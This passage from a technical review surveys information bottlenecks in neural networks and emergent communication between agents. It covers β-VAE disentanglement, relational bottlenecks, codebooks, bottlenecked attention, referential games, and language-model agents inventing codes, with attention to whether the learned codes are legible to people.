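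To find out how often this happens in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods related to the β-VAE, seven sets of pictures and six penalty strengths. They repeated each combination with 50 random seeds, which set the starting point of training. On average, the method explained 37% of the variation in separation scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest. No rule for choosing the strength worked consistently, so tightening the channel did not reliably improve separation.

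Good settings also transferred poorly. The researchers took the setting that scored best with one seed and compared it with a randomly chosen setting. The top-scoring setting did at least as well 80.7% of the time on the same pictures and measure with another seed, but only 54.9% of the time when both the pictures and the measure changed. A designer without labels therefore could not tell a good model from a bad one. Higher separation scores also did not reliably let a classifier learn from fewer examples, although Locatello and colleagues caution that their models seldom separated the factors well enough for a fair test. They did not test whether people found the better-scoring models easier to interpret.

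More recent designs control the amount of information separately from its arrangement. The loss in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) has one term for how much information passes through the bottleneck and another for how that information is distributed across dimensions.

### Different questions for different decoders

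Dividing the work among several decoders can supply the missing assumption. Physicists describe a particle by its mass m and its charge q. They could record m + q and m − q instead without losing information, but answering a question about the mass alone would then require both numbers. In *Operationally meaningful representations of physical systems in neural networks*, Poulsen Nautrup, Metger and colleagues (2020) turned this observation into a training rule. An encoder converts measurements into a code. Several decoders, which the paper calls agents, each receive a question and some of the numbers in the code.

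Training minimises the errors in the answers plus the total count of numbers sent, Σ dim(φᵢ), where φᵢ is the filter that determines which numbers reach decoder i. Each filter must pass on the same numbers for every example. Ordinary gradient training cannot switch a number fully on or off, so the filters add an adjustable amount of noise, σⱼ, to the jth number. The loss includes −Σ log σⱼ, which rewards heavy noise. Enough noise effectively blocks a number, so the loss favours low noise only for numbers that improve the answers.

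The main example has two charged particles whose masses and charges vary. The encoder receives a series of positions for each particle, first after a collision with a known mass and then as it moves near a known charge. Two of the decoders must choose the angle at which to fire a projectile at a particle so that the particle flies into a hole under gravity. They need only the particle's mass for this. The other two must send a particle into a hole through the other particle's electric field, so the charges matter as well.

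After training, the first two numbers in the code varied linearly with the two masses, and the third was close to the product of the charges. The filters sent each mass only to the two decoders that dealt with that particle, and the product only to the two that dealt with the electric field. The force between the particles depends on the product, so no decoder needed the charges individually.

When the encoder was split in two and each half received data about only one particle, neither half could compute the product of the charges, and the code held the two charges separately. The decoders' questions were the same in both versions, so the code changed because of the data each encoder received.

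The method separates two quantities only when some decoders need one without the other. In a test with a pair of qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, the network used 15 of its 20 available numbers, exactly as many as it takes to describe such a pair fully. It reserved three for each individual qubit, but these held combinations of the qubit's x, y and z components. The same decoders needed all three components, so separating them would not have reduced communication. In a three-dimensional grid, one decoder needed x and y, another y and z, and a third x and z, and the network stored the three coordinates in separate numbers.

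These results are consistent with the impossibility theorem, because the questions and their correct answers give the network information about which factors to separate. It is less certain that the learned representations are legible. Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues identified what the numbers represented by plotting them against known masses, charges and coordinates, and they expect harder problems to need further tools. In the particle example, they had also given the code exactly three numbers, as many as the solution needed.

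### Passing on only comparisons

Designers who know that a task depends on how items relate to each other can build that knowledge into the channel. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (Webb, Frankland and colleagues, 2023) defines a relational bottleneck as any mechanism that allows only relations between items to pass from perception to later reasoning. For example, the sequences dog-cat-dog and plane-car-plane both follow the pattern ABA, so a network that receives only comparisons between items gets the same information from both.

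The usual comparison is an inner product. The encoder φ turns each item into a list of numbers, and the network multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, giving ⟨φ(xᵢ), φ(xⱼ)⟩. Suppose identical items score 1 and different items score 0. In both sequences, the first and third items then score 1, and the other two pairs score 0. Applying the same rotation to every list leaves all the inner products unchanged, so the later layers are unaffected by one of the recodings that cause problems for the β-VAE.

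Webb and colleagues connect this to the information bottleneck. A task is relational if the comparisons contain all the information the input has about the target Y. For such a task, the restriction rules out many representations full of irrelevant detail and always leaves at least one that is good enough. It relies on the designer's knowledge of the task instead of a penalty on each bit.

Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020), in *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory*, tested a network of this kind, the Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN). One column of its memory stores the encoder's description of each image, and the other stores a label that a separate controller writes. When a new image arrives, the network compares its description with the stored ones and returns the labels of the closest matches. The controller receives these labels and a measure of how good the match was,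 but never a description of an image.

The researchers used 100 images of written characters. They trained the network on problems made from a few of the images and tested it on problems made from the rest. In the first task, the network had to tell whether two images were the same. In the second, it saw a sample pair of images, which were either the same or different, and had to choose another pair with the same relation. In the third, two rows contained the same three images in any order, and the network had to supply the one missing from the second row. The table gives the results with the fewest training images.

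| Task | Training images | Training problems | ESBN | Best other network | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same or different | 2 | 4 | 100.0% | 72.3% | 50% |
| Matching relations | 5 | 480 | 95.0% | 80.1% | 50% |
| Missing member of three | 5 | 360 | 99.7% | 34.8% | 25% |

One comparison network also had an external memory but let image descriptions reach its controller. It scored 34.0% on the last task, which suggests that the separation mattered more than the memory. The ESBN also wrote similar labels for the same role whether it was processing training images or new ones. Judged by transfer to new cases, this is strong evidence of abstraction.

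These results also depended on a normalisation step that rescaled the images' descriptions relative to the others in the same problem. Without it, the ESBN fell to chance on the first two tasks and to 62.0% on the third. Nearly all the rival networks in the comparison had this step too, so it does not explain the ESBN's lead.

The 2023 review by Webb and colleagues describes a similar pattern in learning to count. The ESBN slowly learned to count out one, two, three and four objects, then quickly mastered higher numbers after five, much as children do. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, took about the same time to learn each new number. The review also contrasts inner products with the Relation Net, which compares pairs of items using a general-purpose learned module. That module can pass on details of the items themselves, and the network generalises less reliably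 to new items.

The drawback is that the later layers cannot do anything that depends on what the items are. Webb and colleagues note that human reasoning mixes concrete and abstract influences, and suggest a softer version that lets some non-relational information through. As for legibility, a table of comparisons is easy to describe because each entry gives the similarity of two known items, but what makes them similar is still hidden in the encoder. The encoder may become more legible too, because *A Relational Inductive Bias for Dimensional Abstraction in Neural Networks* (2024) found that a relational bottleneck can lead a network to represent the features relevant to its task along separate dimensions. But these studies measured learning and generalisation, and did not ask people to read the representations.

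### A fixed stock of internal messages

Human words are discrete, and two people can use the word "cat" successfully although their mental images of cats differ. Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2021), in *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication*, proposed that modules of a network might benefit from a shared vocabulary in the same way. They used vector quantisation, which van den Oord and colleagues had applied to autoencoders in 2017. It works as follows:

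1. A module produces a message, which is a long list of numbers, and the network cuts it into G segments of equal length.
2. The network compares each segment with the L entries of a codebook, a stock of stored lists that all modules share, and finds the nearest entry.
3. It replaces each segment with that entry and joins the results.
4. The receiving module gets only the joined result.

A message can take at most L^G values, so it carries at most G log₂ L bits. With G = 15 segments and L = 30 entries, the limit is about 74 bits, however many numbers the original message contained.

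Choosing the nearest entry is a discrete step with no useful gradient, so training passes the error signal back as if the segment had not been replaced. Two extra terms in the loss keep the segment and its chosen entry close together. One moves the entry towards the segment, and the other, with a weight of 0.25, moves the segment towards the entry.

Liu and colleagues left the rest of each network unchanged. In one test, a transformer answered questions about pictures of coloured shapes, and the researchers quantised the messages that attention carries between positions in its last two layers.

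| Messages | Questions about one object | About two objects | About three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 97.8% | 76.0% | 57.3% |
| 16 segments | 98.0% | 84.0% | 61.3% |
| 8 segments | 98.8% | 88.0% | 62.7% |
| 1 segment | 98.5% | 80.5% | 58.5% |

The gains came mainly on questions that require combining information about several objects, where communication matters most. Narrowing the channel from 16 segments to eight improved results, but a single segment did worse than either on those questions and gave very uneven results from run to run.

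Quantisation also helped networks on data unlike their training data. In eight Atari games, a network predicted how objects would move in stretches of play that began at a different point from those in training. Quantisation raised its average score in all eight games, and the increase was statistically significant at the 5% level in five. In Pong, the score rose from 0.14 to 0.30. On a task of adding up sequences of numbers, quantising a network's inputs or its internal updates helped a little, but quantising the messages between modules helped much more.

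These results concern generalisation, and a codebook entry that improves it could still represent something no person would recognise. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, examined the entries themselves. They inserted codebooks throughout trained transformers, then trained the models further. At each codebook, the model finds the k entries whose directions are most similar to its current activations and passes on only their sum.

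They first used artificial data from a machine with 100 numbered states, each of which could lead to any of ten others. One small transformer used a single entry at a time (k = 1) in both its attention layers and its feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Some of its entries became active almost exactly when the machine was in a particular state. On average, 97.1% of an entry's activations correctly detected its state, compared with 70.5% for the best individual neuron when the researchers set it to catch the same share of cases. When they replaced the feed-forward entries for one state with those for another, the model's predictions shifted almost entirely to the new state.

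The version with the readable entries produced valid moves between states only 63.7% of the time, compared with 96.8% for the original transformer. Allowing 128 entries at once raised this to 95.8% but made the state far more complicated to read. When only the attention layers had codebooks, a single entry was enough to reach 96.4%.

Tamkin and colleagues then tested a language model with 410 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles. With eight active entries in each attention codebook, its accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 50.5% to 46.7%, about the same as the 46.8% scored by a model with 160 million parameters and no codebooks. With 64 active entries, accuracy was 48.4%.

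Some entries responded to recognisable things, such as months of the year, names beginning with B, or football. On a set of simple text patterns, the entries averaged over 30% higher precision than the best matching neurons. The researchers had picked these entries because they looked interpretable, so the comparison does not show how readable a typical entry is. One entry for fighting activated on "the" but not on "quarrel" next to it, which could mislead a reader who looked only at the highlighted word.

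Editing gave better evidence. When the researchers activated entries associated with football, the share of generated texts that mentioned it rose from 7.5% to 47.5%, and to 95% when those entries replaced all the others in their codebooks. For songs, the figures were 20%, 32.5% and 85%. The topic often appeared many words later, where it fitted the context. The entries therefore changed a text's subject as predicted, but the experiments did not test finer features such as style or the flow of an argument.

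### Charging attention for what it writes

Codebooks limit the number of possible messages. Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, instead penalized the amount of information communicated, so communication could vary smoothly from none to unrestricted. The network is a small vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and keeps a running representation of each one. Attention is the only step that moves information between patches. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head adds an update to each patch's representation.

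Murphy placed a variational bottleneck on each of the 36 heads, just before the network writes the update. A decoder converts the noisy code back into an update. The training loss is the usual classification loss plus β times the total information penalty across all heads and patches. Murphy trained a separate model on photographs from 100 categories for each value of β.

| Information that attention writes | Accuracy |
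|---|---|
| None (attention removed) | 69.2% |
| About 1 nat for every ten patches | 70–71% |
| About 1 nat per patch | 72–73% |
| No charge, bottlenecks still in place | About 77% |
| Unmodified transformer | 78.2% |

Without attention, each patch in effect produced its own prediction, and the predictions within a single image often spanned more than 50 categories. As the limit loosened, the predictions converged. Over much of the range, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the information, so the first fractions of a nat raised accuracy the most.

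The strongest limits made individual heads much easier to study. At β = 10, only one of the 36 heads sent appreciable information, and its message carried less than half a nat for 99% of patches. The message was effectively a single positive or negative number. Murphy looked at the patches that received the strongest messages and guessed that the head marked patches that resembled others elsewhere in the image.

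To test this, Murphy took 1,024 patches and pasted copies of each into 4, 16 or 64 other places in its image. The more copies he pasted, the further the head's message moved in the predicted direction. A head with a different role, from the β = 4 model, showed no such pattern. All three models trained at β = 10 from different random seeds had a head that responded to repetition. Because the test changed the images and not the messages, it shows what triggers the message but not how the message affects the rest of the network.

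Loosening the limit increased the number of active heads from four at β = 4 to fourteen at β = 1 and all 36 at β = 0.01. Murphy found a head resembling the repetition detector in both the β = 4 and β = 1 models, but few other close matches between the two. Individual heads became harder to interpret as their roles diversified.

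## Limiting vocabulary and message length between agents

Two separate agents that can send each other only a few discrete symbols have a much narrower channel than modules inside one network, which learn together and can exchange long lists of numbers. The agents' channel is also more like human speech, and researchers hoped that such agents would invent languages with word-like parts that people could learn to read. Most of the founding experiments date from 2017 to 2020 and used small networks that started with no knowledge of any language. More recently, researchers have run similar experiments with language models as the agents.

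### The referential game

The standard experiment is the referential game, a version of the signalling game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. A sender sees an object and sends a message made of symbols that mean nothing at the start. A receiver sees only the message and has to pick the object from a set of candidates. In a reconstruction game, the receiver has to name all the object's properties instead. Both agents get a reward if the receiver is right. Anand and colleagues note that the two versions become the same game once the candidates include every possible object.

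A message of L symbols from a vocabulary of V symbols can take V^L forms, so the capacity of the channel is L log₂ V bits. Channels with very different vocabulary sizes and message lengths can therefore have nearly the same capacity. Three symbols from a vocabulary of 100 allow a million messages, or 19.9 bits, and 20 symbols from a vocabulary of two carry 20 bits.

Choosing a discrete symbol blocks ordinary gradient training, as it does with codebooks. Researchers either increase the probability of choices that led to a reward, or replace the choice with a smooth approximation during training.

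### Bits favour one code and memory the other

Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning*, give an example that separates limits on message length from limits on memory. Suppose objects combine five shapes with five colours, and messages consist of binary symbols. A holistic code numbers the 25 combinations, which takes 5 bits. A compositional code encodes shape and colour separately and needs 3 bits to distinguish the five values of each, so a message takes 6 bits. But the compositional code requires an agent to remember only 10 entries instead of 25, and this difference grows with the number of properties.

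| Objects | Holistic: bits per message | Holistic: entries | Compositional: bits per message | Compositional: entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five shapes, five colours | 5 | 25 | 6 | 10 |
| Six properties with ten values each | 20 | 1,000,000 | 24 | 60 |

The smallest channel that allows a distinct message for every object rules out the compositional code and leaves only the holistic one. Limited memory is the only factor here that might favour compositional structure.

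The extra bit comes from rounding. Five values need 2.3 bits, but a block of two-valued symbols needs three symbols to represent them. With a vocabulary of five, one symbol can name the shape and another the colour, which makes the compositional code as short as the holistic one. So the effect of a tight channel depends on both its capacity and how well its symbols match the properties.

### Looking for the right capacity

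Resnick and colleagues expected compositional codes to appear only when the channel was wide enough for the language and the networks were large enough to learn its rules but too small to memorise the training examples. They tested this on the second case in the table, a language of a million strings, each listing the values of six properties. The sender turned a string into a message of 19 to 25 bits, and the receiver had to rebuild the string. The researchers varied network size from about 72,000 to 1.5 million parameters and trained each combination of network size and message length ten times. The test strings contained a pair of values that never occurred together in training.

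To measure structure, they divided the message positions among the six properties and calculated how much uncertainty about each property remained after reading only the positions assigned to it. The division that leaves the least uncertainty gives a score called residual entropy, which is 0 for a fully compositional code and 1 for a code whose parts reveal nothing when read separately.

No network succeeded with 19 bits, which cannot distinguish a million strings. None succeeded with 20 bits either, although that is just enough, and Resnick and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training. With 22 bits or more, networks above about 366,000 parameters almost always handled new strings. Fully compositional codes needed 24 bits, the width at which each property can have its own block. Larger networks could succeed with fewer bits than smaller ones, but only by using codes that were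 not compositional. In this range, narrowing the channel made successful codes less structured. However, the score counts some systematic codes as unstructured. For example, a code that treated the string as a six-digit number and wrote it in binary would mix the properties across positions.

The results confirmed the lower limits on the channel and on network size. The expected upper limit, a size beyond which networks would memorise instead of generalising, did not appear. Only a few networks memorised, even among the largest. In one such run, with 24 bits and 971,400 parameters, the agents rebuilt every training string but none of the validation strings. Tests with a smaller language of 10,000 strings showed no upper limit either. Resnick and colleagues suggest that their networks may still have been too small to store the whole table, or that the design itself favoured structure. They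 call the missing limit an open question.

### Structure from a small vocabulary and no memory

An earlier paper, *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017), combined a limit on symbols with a limit on memory. It used 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles. One agent, A-BOT, saw the object. The other, Q-BOT, had to report two of its attributes, such as colour and shape, and only Q-BOT knew which two. In each exchange, Q-BOT sent one symbol and A-BOT answered with one. After two exchanges, Q-BOT guessed. The agents reached near-perfect scores in training in all three settings tested, but with very different codes.

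| Question symbols | Answer symbols | A-BOT's memory | Code that the agents developed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Kept between rounds | A-BOT mostly ignored the questions, and its two answers together named the whole object |
| 3 | 12 | Kept between rounds | The first question gave the task, and the two answers together named a pair of values |
| 3 | 4 | Erased between rounds | Each question named an attribute, and each answer named its value |

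In the first setting, the answers 14 then 31 meant a red filled triangle, and so did 40 then 1. The agents had no agreed code for objects they had not seen, and succeeded on only 25.6% of them. In the second setting, the meaning of an answer depended on the round and the task, and Kottur and colleagues found the code very hard to interpret, even though the vocabulary seemed ideal for a compositional code, with one question for each of the three attributes and one answer for each of the 12 values. Only the third setting gave individual symbols a stable meaning. For example, when Q-BOT asked about colour, the answer 1 always meant blue.

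The third setting left so few alternatives because the agents had few symbols and A-BOT had no memory. Two attributes have 16 possible combinations of values, and two four-valued answers have exactly 16 forms, so every pair of answers is needed. An A-BOT without memory gives the same answer to a repeated question, so Q-BOT has to ask two different ones. With three questions and three possible pairs of attributes, each question has to serve two pairs, for instance colour with shape and colour with style. If Q-BOT chooses both questions in advance, the answer to that question can depend only on the attribute the two pairs share, which is colour. The structure comes from reusing the same few symbols across several tasks. Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues similarly separated physical quantities by giving different questions to different decoders. Having only 16 answer pairs would not have produced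 this structure by itself, because an A-BOT that remembered the round could have assigned them in any order.

### Wider channels, and generalisation without structure

In the most thorough test of channel size, *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) trained pairs of agents on a reconstruction game. The inputs had two to four attributes, with four to 100 possible values for each. The researchers varied the vocabulary from five to 100 symbols and the message length from two to eight symbols, keeping only settings with enough possible messages to give each input its own. They trained the agents on 90% of the inputs and tested them on the rest, which contained new combinations of familiar values.

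The variety of the inputs mattered most. Agents trained on two attributes with ten values each failed completely on new combinations, while those trained on two attributes with 100 values each handled nearly all of them. To test whether the larger number of examples explained this, Chaabouni and colleagues drew 10,000 inputs from spaces of different sizes. Accuracy on new combinations was 92.7% when those inputs filled the whole space, 66.7% when they covered about half of it and 22.8% when they covered a quarter. In a fuller space, each value occurs alongside more values of the other attribute, so it is easier to see that the two vary separately. These results also weaken Kottur and colleagues' evidence of poor generalisation, since their world had only 64 objects.

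Narrow channels did not help. For large input spaces, the smallest channel that worked had on average 5.9 times as many possible messages as there were inputs, about 2.6 bits more than the minimum. Widening the channel further did not harm generalisation. With two attributes of 100 values each, two symbols from a vocabulary of 100 are enough for a perfectly compositional code, but every attempt to train agents with that channel failed. A person can write this code down in a sentence, so the problem was learning, not capacity. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026) argues for routinely comparing learned codes with a known code like this one, because experiments that compare learned codes only with each other cannot show whether the channel was too narrow or training did not find a good code.

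Later work has sometimes reported this result backwards. Hazra, Dixit and Sen (2020), in *Infinite use of finite means*, credit Chaabouni and colleagues with showing that generalisation improves when the number of messages equals the number of inputs. Their own experiments suggest the opposite. They trained a speaker to tell a listener which object to push or pull on a small grid. With a narrow channel, the speaker had trouble settling on a distinct message for each instruction, and the listener then ignored the messages or learned a fixed sequence of moves that earned a small reward. Hazra and colleagues still consider a small vocabulary necessary for compositional codes, but they added separate rewards for informative messages and for actions that depended on the messages.

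Chaabouni and colleagues also tested whether codes that worked on new inputs were compositional. One of their measures, positional disentanglement, finds the two attributes that each position in the message gives the most information about. It takes the difference between those two amounts of information and divides it by the entropy of the position. The average over positions is 1 if each position concerns a single attribute. They also used topographic similarity and a third measure that ignores the order of symbols. At least one of the three measures correlated significantly with accuracy on new combinations of attributes in only four of 141 settings. In one representative setting, languages with more than 98% accuracy had positional disentanglement scores from 0.02 to 0.72.

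Of the languages that scored above 0.5 on positional disentanglement, 90% exceeded 80% accuracy on new combinations, compared with only 11% of those that scored above 0.5 on topographic similarity. A language in which each position in a message has a distinct role is therefore likely to generalise, but others may generalise without this structure.

Two languages, both with three-symbol messages and over 99% accuracy, differed in how easy they were to interpret. In one, the receiver could name the first attribute 89% of the time from the third symbol alone, and the second attribute 68% of the time from the second symbol alone. The first symbol resolved most of the remaining ambiguity. In the other language, the receiver could not name either attribute more than 8% of the time from any single symbol. Chaabouni and colleagues could partly interpret the first language and found highly entangled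 ones like the second much harder. They give no other evidence that compositional codes are easier for people to interpret.

To measure how easily new networks could learn the codes, Chaabouni and colleagues froze a sender, trained a fresh receiver on its messages and recorded how fast it learned. In the representative setting, learning speed correlated with positional disentanglement at 0.87 when the new receiver had the same design as the old one, at 0.71 when it had a tenth as many hidden units and at 0.35 when it had a different architecture. The original training never required codes that new receivers could learn easily, which may explain why structure was so rare. The effect of channel width is less certain. Topographic similarity and the order-free score both fell as the channel widened, but positional disentanglement did not show the same trend. The researchers treat this as a flaw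 in the two scores, arguing that a good measure should not depend on the channel, but narrower channels may also have made some codes more structured.

### Success without meaning

In games with photographs, the agents sometimes agreed on codes that had nothing to do with what the pictures showed. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) repeated an earlier game in which the sender and receiver saw the same two pictures, always of different kinds of thing. The sender knew which was the target and sent one symbol. A pretrained image network supplied the agents with descriptions of the pictures.

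After training, the two agents agreed almost perfectly about which pictures resembled each other (a correlation of 0.98), but their similarity judgments poorly matched the similarities in the original image descriptions (0.33). Two pictures of avocados that had started out very similar became dissimilar for the sender, while a picture of a cabin in a field became nearly identical to one of a telephone. On average, pictures of the same thing moved apart, when they should have moved closer together if the agents had dropped detail and kept the category.

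Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the pictures with random noise, which the agents had never seen in training. The receiver still picked the target 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Swapping which of the two noise patterns was the target changed the sender's preferred symbol in more than 99% of cases, so the symbols reflected a comparison between the two inputs and did not name anything in them.

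In a harder version of the game, the receiver saw different pictures of the same two kinds of thing, so that low-level details of a particular photograph would be less useful. Only 19 of 100 training runs succeeded. The agents from the best run still reached 87% on noise, slightly above their 83% on pictures.

The main experiments used a vocabulary of 100 symbols, but the same patterns appeared with vocabularies of two to 1,000 symbols. With two symbols, the channel carries one bit, which is enough for the task because the sender sees both pictures and only has to indicate which one has more of some property. Any property works if the receiver can measure it too. The small vocabulary removed almost everything about the pictures except a comparison that no person would have chosen.

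Agents also fail to economise as speakers do. In human languages, frequent words tend to be short, a pattern known as Zipf's law of abbreviation, but the agents' codes in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019) did not follow it. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* summarises the result as showing that learned codes are inefficient unless training puts explicit pressure on length. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study with a similar result, in which repeated games led pretrained models that handle both text and images to efficient conventions, provided that training optimised success and message cost together.

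### Tests from 2026

*Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (Kaszyński, 2026) comes close to a direct test of the five-by-five example. Kaszyński trained agents on simulated videos of a ball that slides down a ramp and bounces. The ball had one of five levels of elasticity and one of five levels of friction. Two senders each watched a different ball, and a receiver had to tell from their messages which ball was more elastic and which had more friction. In one version, a message had two positions with five possible symbols each. In the other, it was a single symbol from a vocabulary of 25. Both versions allowed 25 different messages.

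When messages had two positions, 43 of 80 runs (54%) passed Kaszyński's threshold for a compositional code. These runs were 79.3% accurate on new combinations of elasticity and friction, compared with 75.9% for the two-position runs that stayed holistic and 71.2% for runs with one symbol, which has no parts to specialise. So the form of the message mattered at a fixed capacity. Chaabouni and colleagues found generalisation without compositional structure, but mainly in large input spaces. The input space here has only 25 combinations, so the results may not conflict.

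Two slots alone did not reliably produce structure. Kaszyński also replaced the receivers with untrained ones at regular intervals, which keeps a code learnable. Without this step, only 20% of runs produced compositional codes. Penalising the entropy of the messages while making the receiver guess before the message was complete produced no compositional codes. Pressure for efficiency alone therefore failed here, as expected from the bit counts in the five-by-five example.

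Dividing the video among four agents, so that each saw only some of the frames, produced compositional codes in all 80 runs and raised accuracy on new combinations to 98.3%. Kaszyński attributes this to the number of agents rather than the extra bandwidth, because a single sender with a longer message did not have the same effect. The comparison is not quite even, since that sender had four symbols and the four agents had two each, or eight in total. Blanking one position in the code lowered accuracy by about 15% on the property it encoded and by less than 3% on the other, so a person who knew what a position meant could predict the effect of removing it.

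Language models start the game with knowledge of words, numbers and codes, which the earlier agents lacked. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had two copies of GPT-5.4-mini play 200 rounds with eight objects that differed in colour, shape and size. The models' weights did not change, so the agents could learn only from a record of the last 20 rounds and, in some versions, a private notebook of up to 150 words. The researchers varied the number of possible messages from four to 125. The receiver chose among four candidates, so chance accuracy was 25%.

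| Possible messages | Accuracy with a notebook | Accuracy without a notebook | Runs of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 54% | 54% | 8 |
| 25 | 87% | 75% | 3 |
| 64 | 76% | 58% | 3 |

Having exactly eight messages for eight objects gave the worst results in the table, which agrees with what Chaabouni and colleagues had found in trained networks. Some runs succeeded, others scored low to the end, and few fell in between. If two objects shared a message early on, both agents had to find and agree on the one unused message, and they rarely did. With spare messages, the sender could move one of the objects to any unused one.

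Having exactly as many messages as objects did not produce structure either. Each of the eight messages consisted of three two-valued symbols, so each property could have had its own position. But only 48 of the 40,320 ways to assign eight messages to eight objects have that form. Average topographic similarity at this capacity was 0.16 with a notebook and 0.20 without, compared with 1 for a perfect code, and most agents at every capacity used something like a lookup table. Eight entries also fit easily into the notebook's 150 words, so agents had little reason to prefer a code with fewer entries. Most other settings in the study had only one run, and Talebirad and colleagues describe their results as indicative.

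Message length and vocabulary size again mattered independently of the number of possible messages. With a notebook, agents that sent two symbols from a vocabulary of five (25 possible messages) reached 87%, while agents that sent three symbols from a vocabulary of three (27 possible messages) reached 65%.

In their first game, Anand and colleagues made a lookup table impractical by using the 4,096 four-letter objects from the earlier example and showing each agent only the last 19 rounds in its prompt. The sender was GLM-5 and the receiver was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, again with fixed weights. Between rounds of play, a third model read each agent's scored games and rewrote that agent's instructions. The 12-bit channel had exactly enough room for a three-bit block per letter.

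This time the exact fit worked, and the receiver identified 90.6% of objects that had never come up in play. A receiver without the code would have reached 58.9% by matching repeated letters to repeated blocks. The sender's code had 95% of the topographic similarity of a perfect letter-by-letter code. Both sets of instructions listed the eight letters in order and numbered them in binary, a scheme that a language model has already learned. Anand and colleagues say their experiments do not show how much of the structure came from this prior learning.

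Their second game is the earlier case in which separate blocks for the three letters do not fit the 8-bit channel but a base-six code does. The same method reached at most 11.2% accuracy on new objects, where chance is 5%. The receiver had trouble finding the sender's rule but could apply it, since its accuracy rose to 96.8% when the prompt stated the rule. One successful round in the first game can reveal the codes for up to four letters, while one in the second establishes nothing certain about any single letter. Even if the receiver knows what kind of rule to look for, it needs about three successful rounds in its window to work out the whole rule, and the window held 1.2 on average.

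Anand and colleagues then penalised sender instructions that reused a message, kept successful rounds in the receiver's window for longer and trained the sender first. With Claude Opus 4.8 rewriting the instructions, one of ten runs learned the full rule and reached 87.8% on new objects, while the other nine averaged 14.1%. With GPT-5.6 Sol in that role, all four runs succeeded. In one of the failed runs, the receiver's instructions split the eight symbols into groups of three, three and two, as if each letter still had its own block. The two games also differ in the number of objects and candidates, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of channel size. The contrast is consistent with the view that codes with separate parts are favoured when a code must be learned from a few examples, and that agents have more difficulty reaching a shared code when the channel is too narrow for those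 parts.

The successful codes were legible only through the agents' instructions, which explained in English how to turn a message into a number, divide it by 36 and then by 6, and look up each digit. Without those instructions, nobody could interpret the messages, which were strings such as wpppwwwp.

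## Noise, new learners and the cost of complex codes

If an orderly code and a lookup table both fit a channel, the channel's size gives agents no reason to prefer the orderly code. Researchers have looked for a reason in other constraints on human communication. Messages get garbled, children learn a language from a limited number of examples, and people can handle only so much detail at once. Each of these can make one code work less well than another of the same length.

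### Noise

Kuciński, Kołodziej and colleagues (2021), in *Catalytic Role Of Noise And Necessity Of Inductive Biases*, compare two codes for four objects.

| Object | Orderly code | Scrambled code |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | aa | aa |
| Red circle | ba | bb |
| Green square | ab | ab |
| Green circle | bb | ba |

In the orderly code, the first letter gives the shape and the second gives the colour. Suppose noise gives each letter a 10% chance of changing to the other letter. Under either code, 19% of messages then arrive damaged. One wrong letter in the orderly code makes one property wrong. In the scrambled code, a wrong first letter makes both properties wrong, turning a red square into a green circle, for example. On average, the receiver gets 0.20 properties wrong per message with the orderly code and 0.28 with the scrambled one. This difference matters only if agents get credit for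 partly correct answers, because both codes succeed 81% of the time under an all-or-nothing reward.

Kuciński and colleagues proved a general version of this. Their loss is

E[H(ρ(f′, f))],

where f is the object's true properties, f′ is what the receiver infers from the damaged message, ρ counts the properties that differ, and H is any strictly increasing function. Suppose there are at least two properties, all with the same number of values, and a message has one symbol per property and a vocabulary of one symbol per value. Among codes that give every object its own message, the ones with the lowest loss are then exactly those in which each symbol encodes one property. With a vocabulary of V symbols, this holds for any chance of error above zero and below (V − 1)/V. At that upper limit, the symbol that arrives carries no information about the symbol sent.

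The theorem assumes that the sender receives the properties already separated and that the receiver knows the code. In the experiments, networks had to learn both the properties and the code from pictures of objects with four shapes and four colours, using two symbols from a vocabulary of five. Average topographic similarity over 100 runs was 0.79 without noise, peaked at 0.87 when the chance of error was 0.1, and then declined. Accuracy fell as noise increased. With a vocabulary of eight, noise up to 0.08 made no difference to topographic similarity, which peaked at 0.88 when noise was 0.24. The theorem allows noise of up to 0.8 for five symbols, so the useful range was much narrower in practice.

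Noise also reduces capacity. At an error rate of 0.1, two five-valued symbols can carry at most about 3.3 bits instead of 4.6. But unlike a cut in vocabulary, noise makes it matter which message stands for which thing, because mistakes do the least harm when similar messages stand for similar things. Burgess and colleagues used the same reasoning to explain why noisy codes in a β-VAE become smooth.

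Most of the structure in these experiments did not come from noise, however. Without noise, the agents' codes already scored 0.79, whereas a random one-to-one code with five symbols would score below 0.2. The receiver had separate outputs for colour and shape, and training rewarded each separately. To test the effect of this setup, the researchers shuffled the 16 combinations of colour and shape and gave them new pairs of labels. The agents' codes then had one symbol for each new label and were no longer compositional in terms of colour and shape.

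This agrees with another theorem in the paper, a discrete counterpart of Locatello and colleagues' theorem. If all combinations are equally common, shuffling them leaves the data unchanged, so nothing in the data distinguishes colour and shape from any other pair of properties. Noise therefore strengthens whatever division into properties training rewards, and the code is legible only if people use the same division. Kuciński and colleagues also warn that under less restrictive conditions noise could favour error-correcting codes, which protect messages without being compositional.

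### New learners

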